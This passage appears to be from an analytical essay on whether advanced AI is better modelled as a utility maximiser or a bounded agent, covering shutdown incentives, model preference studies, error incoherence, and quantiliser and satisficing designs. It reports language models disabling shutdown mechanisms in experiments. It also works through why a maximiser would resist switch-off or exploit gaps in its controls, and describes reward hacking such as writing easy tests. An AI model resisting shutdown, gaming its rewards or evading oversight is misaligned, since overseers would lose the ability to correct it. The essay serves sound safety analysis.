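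The alleged causes would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, the planners needed new data about the building, which neither a better AI system nor a more careful officer could have found in the old file. If someone ignored a warning, the data existed, but the person who approved the strike either didn't see it or wasn't persuaded by it. If people relied too much on the AI system, they accepted a recommendation they had the means to question. Planners can also use outdated intelligence without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed out-of-date maps and databases.

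According to a rational choice model, planners should spend the most time checking targets where a mistake would kill the most civilians. Requiring a human to approve each strike is not enough reason to predict that they will. At 1,000 targets a day, an error rate of 0.5% would mean five wrong targets, and an officer who approves hundreds of correct ones learns to expect the next to be correct too.

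In the mammography trial, researchers could count the missed cancers because they followed the women until the next screening. A military rarely has such a record, and it cannot tell from one disaster how often its reviewers catch errors. Airport security services have a similar problem, so they use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records how many the screeners notice. An organisation that supervises AI could likewise plant known errors among the recommendations, in exercises if real operations would be too dangerous. If its reviewers caught 12 of 40 planted errors, and the AI made 20 real errors in every 1,000 recommendations, the organisation should expect about 14 of the real errors to get through.

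## Whether advanced AI is better modelled as a maximiser or as a bounded agent

An organisation that plants known errors in an AI's work to test its reviewers assumes that the AI's real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones. This is reasonable if the AI goes wrong by accident. But an AI that plans well and pursues a goal its owners did not intend will choose actions that reviewers are unlikely to question. Much of the writing on advanced AI assumes such an agent, an expected utility maximiser with the wrong utility function. A bounded agent could also do great harm, but an analyst would look for different warning signs and recommend different precautions.

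### The case for the maximiser model

One argument for modelling advanced AI as a maximiser is the money pump. If an AI agent that trades computing capacity has circular preferences and loses one cent on each of 100,000 swaps a day, it loses $1,000 a day. Rivals will exploit it until its owner retrains or replaces it. Developers also reward agents for results during training, and an agent that undoes its own work gets worse results. More training should therefore make agents more consistent. An agent whose preferences meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms ranks gambles by expected utility.

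The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) that systems able to improve themselves will come to express their goals as utility functions and protect those functions from change. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) added that most goals require physical and computational resources, so a rational system will usually try to acquire more of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. An agent that makes paperclips and one that looks for a cancer cure have different goals, but both are more likely to succeed if they stay in operation, keep their present goals and control more resources.

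An expected-utility maximiser might resist being switched off. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 for finishing a repair schedule and 0 otherwise. If nobody interferes, it finishes 95% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that the operators will switch it off first. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.95 if it disables the switch. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it values only the finished schedule and not its own survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", quoted in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025).

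Language models have also resisted shutdown in experiments. Each model had several tasks to complete and was warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued with the tasks. But most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. An agent that cared only about finishing its tasks would have no reason to treat the two differently, so simple maximisation does not explain the whole pattern.

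### What consistency leaves open

The money pump argument gives an agent a reason to rank outcomes consistently, but not to rank any particular outcome first. An agent that wanted only to stop whenever someone told it to would be consistent, and nobody could drain its money. Concluding that a consistent agent will be dangerous also requires a premise about what it wants.

Some theorists have tried to supply that premise by counting possible goals. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states and is switched off in only one. If every ranking of the states is equally likely, a maximiser stays on in 90% of cases. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this reasoning to agents that do not maximise. In the ten-state example, an agent that picks at random between its two favourite states also stays on 90% of the time, so this less demanding way of choosing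 does not make shutdown more likely if the agent's goals are arbitrary.

Developers, however, train models on human text and reward particular behaviour rather than drawing goals at random, which could make a willingness to be switched off much more or much less common than one in ten. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad disputes that such theorems support the claim that agents with many different goals will seek power and disempower humanity.

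Developers could try to make the agent value obedience, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose the agent with the repair schedule gets a utility r for shutting down when the operators press a button. The schedule is worth 0.95 on average, so if r is 0.5, the agent prefers that they don't press it. If r is 1.5, it prefers to be shut down, and might make an alarming mistake on purpose to get them to press the button. It is indifferent only if r is exactly 0.95, and even then a harder schedule, which it would finish 80% of the time, would make it prefer shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved more generally that an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often care whether the button is pressed, and will then try to prevent or cause it.

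Benavoli and colleagues propose dropping the continuity axiom, so that obeying a shutdown instruction counts for infinitely more than finishing any task. They acknowledge that an AI could not easily learn this priority from examples of people's preferences. The priority could also make the agent useless, because if it covers small risks, the agent should abandon any amount of work to reduce its chance of disobeying from one in a million to one in two million.

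Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what its owner wants, which gives it a reason to consult her. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The table shows the plan's expected value to her if the agent acts at once and if it asks permission first.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2.0 |
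| Asks an owner who always judges the plan correctly | 6.0 |
| Asks an owner who is wrong 30% of the time | 3.0 |
| Asks an owner who is wrong 45% of the time | 1.5 |

An agent that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking a person to approve it, and loses whenever that person wrongly stops it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people are boundedly rational, an agent can stay under their supervision only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what they want. The bounded rationality of the people in charge is therefore part of the risk, even if the agent is fully rational.

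### How consistent models' preferences are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have anything like a utility function. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of them. They then gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit this formula as closely as possible:

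P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of preferences were circular, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the weighted average of their prizes, as expected utility theory requires. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

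Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The results were mixed on the goals that the maximiser model predicts. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed, but most were strongly averse to gaining power by force.

Mazeika and colleagues' method makes preferences look somewhat more orderly than individual answers do. They presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. This sensibly removes the effect of order from a measure of values, but order can still affect the answer an operator gets by asking a question once. The models were also those available by early 2025, and they were mostly choosing between sentences, with nothing to gain or lose.

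### When preferences do not motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. They used seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and first confirmed that the models' choices were consistent. For each model and subject, they fitted a single ranking of outcomes. These rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

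The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a supposed competition. In the main test, each model was told that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared pairs of texts without knowing which prompt had produced each one. If the promised outcome made no difference, each version should win half the time.

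| First version of the prompt | Second version | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Stresses the need for excellent work | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises money for a harmful cause | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A direct instruction had a large effect, so the models could write better, but even a promise to save 1,000 lives did not produce better work than no promise. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

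This weakens the inference from a consistent ranking to a motive. A maximiser that cared about the promised outcome would put in more effort whenever effort made the outcome more likely, so an analyst who took the ranking as the model's utility function would have predicted behaviour that did not occur. However, the models did write worse for harmful causes, so the consequences described in a prompt can affect their work. Training against helping with harm may produce that effect without any general habit of pursuing preferred outcomes.

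The test covers only writing quality, and the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional. Zhou and Ackerman also could not afford to test the most advanced models. They mention another study in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and their refusals to help. Preferences may therefore guide what a model recommends or declines to do even if they do not make it work harder.

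Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, looked for a different gap, between how well a model typically answers and the best it could do, judged by the standard its developers trained it to meet. Their models included GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Training towards the standard reduced the gap but did not close it. Combining several answers also reduced it, as did longer reasoning, up to a point. In mathematics and programming, though, they defined a perfectly rational model as one that is always right. A model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem therefore counts as irrational, even if it makes the best use of what it knows.

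### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

A model with a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a model that loses its way should go wrong differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used bias and variance to measure this difference. They ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times in most tests, and split its error into a consistent part and a part that changed between runs:

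error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, when all the error is consistent, to 1, when it all comes from variation between runs. Suppose two programs each pass 80% of their tests on average. The first fails the same two tests out of ten on every run, so its incoherence is 0. The second has an 80% chance of passing each test on every run. For each test, its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8.

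Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent.

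Model size had a less regular effect. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that greater size helped them learn where to go more than it helped them stay on the path.

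Incoherence can also rise because a model has improved. If a larger model raises its chance of passing every hard test from 5% to 50%, its error falls from 0.95 to 0.50, while its incoherence rises from 5% to 50%. This possibility makes the result on model size harder to interpret. It does not easily explain the result on reasoning length, because the long and short attempts had similar accuracy.

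Averaging several attempts made o4-mini more consistent, as theory predicts. If bias² is 0.4 and variance is 0.6, averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.15 and leaves the bias unchanged, so incoherence falls from 60% to 27%. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced incoherence slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. As with Lorup's model, a larger budget can help even if an unusually long attempt is a bad sign.

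Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tests can only partly support this, because they used models from 2025 and tasks with clear right answers, where they believe there was no serious mismatch between what developers rewarded and what developers wanted. They expect that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. The consistent errors on Wasif and colleagues' eye charts do not contradict the finding about long reasoning, because those errors came mostly from quick answers to a simple task.

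### What each model implies for risk

Suppose an AI system controls a relief valve and makes the wrong decision 1% of the time. Its operators could run it three times and follow the majority decision. How much this reduces errors depends on why the system makes them.

| Cause of the errors | Errors found in tests | Error rate with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | 1% | 0.03% |
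| The same mistake in the same situations | 1%, if the tests include those situations | 1% |
| Deliberate pursuit of a wrong goal | Possibly none | Depends on when an error serves the goal |

If the system's errors are accidents, the operators can estimate their frequency from past cases, add backups and allow time for recovery, as they would for human error. If it pursues a wrong goal, past frequencies may be misleading, because it can behave well until it has an opportunity to pursue that goal. It then resembles a bank that looks for assets whose risk weights understate their risk, and the operators need to ask what it could gain from each gap in their controls. They should also keep it away from actions they cannot reverse.

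Even if an agent is a perfect maximiser and an analyst knows its goal, she may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how patients in its training data respond. The analyst wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one level. Two sets of beliefs fit all the training data equally well. Under one, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first would succeed for 80% and the second for 40%.

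The AI would maximise successes in either case, but it would choose opposite treatments. The house owner with a false belief about fires posed the same problem. Bellot and colleagues prove that an analyst can sometimes use past behaviour to rule out a decision under new conditions, and that this is more likely if those conditions were already common in the training data.

An agent can be both goal-directed and bounded. A chess player wants to win and still overlooks moves. An AI system might pursue a wrong goal but often fail because it loses track of its plan. If a harmful plan has 20 steps and the system completes each with a 90% chance, the whole plan succeeds 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. These failures would protect people from such a system at first, but developers work hard to remove them because they also spoil useful work.

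The two theories therefore describe different parts of the risk. Investigators can use the maximiser model to predict where an agent's efforts would lead if they succeeded, and the bounded model to predict how often and in what ways they fail. A clumsy, half-finished attempt to copy a password file may still be deliberate, so an investigator who finds one should check whether the system's other failures point to the same goal. One strange action is weak evidence of a hidden goal if the system does something different each time she repeats the situation.

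### Satisficing as a safety design

If the danger comes from maximising the wrong thing, developers might build AI systems that stop at "good enough". Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It went round in a small circle collecting the same bonus and never finished the race. An AI with a modest points target might have met that target by racing normally.

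Stuart Armstrong objected to this idea in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose an AI accepts any plan with an expected output of at least nine paperclips, such as a 90% chance of making ten. It could make the paperclips itself, or it could build a maximiser that would cover the world in paperclip factories. Both plans meet the target, and the AI's standard gives it no reason to reject the second.

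One reply is that the AI would probably think of making ten paperclips, and stop searching, before it thought of designing a new AI. But with a difficult target, it might reject all the ordinary plans and then consider building a maximiser. Another reply is that building a maximiser takes effort, but this deters the AI only if it counts effort against a plan and can't build a maximiser easily. Designers could also forbid the AI to build maximisers, though they would then need a definition that covers every way of delegating a task.

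### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact design called the quantiliser. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser starts with ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the top 10%.

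Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and one of them would cause a disaster. The disaster's harm is 10 million, which the utility function leaves out. The plans' measured benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the disastrous plan has the highest measured benefit.

| How the AI chooses | Average measured benefit | Chance of disaster | Expected harm |
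|---|---|---|---|
| Like an ordinary person | 50 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| From the top 10% | 95 | 1% | 100,000 |
| From the top 1% | 99.5 | 10% | 1 million |
| Always the best plan | 100 | 100% | 10 million |

The guarantee follows from the way the quantiliser chooses. If D(a) is the probability of action a among ordinary actions, the quantiliser takes it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

A quantiliser chooses at random from the top fraction q of a baseline distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline, so the expected harm cannot exceed 1/q times the baseline level, or ten times when q = 0.1. The designers do not have to know which plan is disastrous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

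The same limit answers Armstrong's objection. If a person would build a maximiser in one case in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will do so in at most one case in 100,000. But this protection depends on the distribution of ordinary actions. If designers take it from the records of programmers who routinely hand their work to AI agents, delegating to another AI will no longer be rare in it. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution would come from.

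Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires five particular steps in a row, and an ordinary person takes each with a probability of 1%. She causes the disaster once in 10 billion attempts on average. An AI that quantilises each step separately could take each with a probability of 10%, which makes the disaster 100,000 times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this problem, but the AI then needs a collection of complete, ordinary plans.

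Carey adds that the guarantee can fail if actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of the ordinary actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful actions have the highest measured utility, the quantiliser will choose only those. Expected net harm then rises from zero to 100, so it is no longer limited to ten times the ordinary level.

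He also tried quantilisers in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. The systems learned from recordings of people doing each task, and each task had a misleading score. For instance, the robot scored points for leaning forward, and a maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers at all three intended tasks. But compared with a system that imitated all the recordings, a quantiliser did clearly better only at hopping, and quantilisers did somewhat worse at the other two tasks. A lack of data may be one reason, since the best tenth of 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games.

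Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a general safety measure because it would restrict everything the AI plans and does. The loss of capability can be large. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes any outcome at most ten times as likely as it is in ordinary attempts. This keeps rare disasters unlikely, but it also means that if an ordinary attempt at a hard mathematical problem succeeds once in a million tries, the quantiliser succeeds at most once in 100,000.

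DeepMind's paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an AI plans. Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If developers reward it for the tests only when the program passes them, it has a reason to write easy tests. The developers can instead reward the tests immediately, based on whether a person approves of them, and ignore what happens later. The paper cites experiments in which this method prevented such multi-step tricks. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and explores agents that have no utility function to maximise.

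### SITAlign

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of separate minimums for separate goals to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one goal, such as helpfulness, and sets minimum scores for others, such as harmlessness. It changes how a trained model selects each token, without retraining the model. At each step, it takes ten likely next tokens and estimates how a complete answer continuing with each would score on every goal. It then makes the tokens with better scores more likely, and gives extra weight to any goal that would otherwise fall below its minimum.

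The researchers first checked whether setting a minimum for harmlessness made sense. They scored answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. This suggested that pushing the score much higher would bring little benefit. With a minimum for harmlessness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximises a weighted mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, though the mixture method scored higher on harmlessness.

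The tests used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, and used GPT-4 as the judge. SITAlign still maximises its main goal, so a model could exploit a faulty measure of helpfulness while meeting every minimum. The researchers leave open whether their method reduces this problem.

The minimum can also allow very harmful answers, because it applies to the expected score instead of to each answer. Suppose 90% of a model's possible answers to a question score −2 for harmlessness and 10% score −36, the worst possible score. The average is −5.4, so the model meets the minimum of −12. This model would fail Simon's original rule for risky choices, which requires every possible outcome to reach the minimum. An operator who needs that level of safety would have to check each finished answer and withhold any that score below the minimum.
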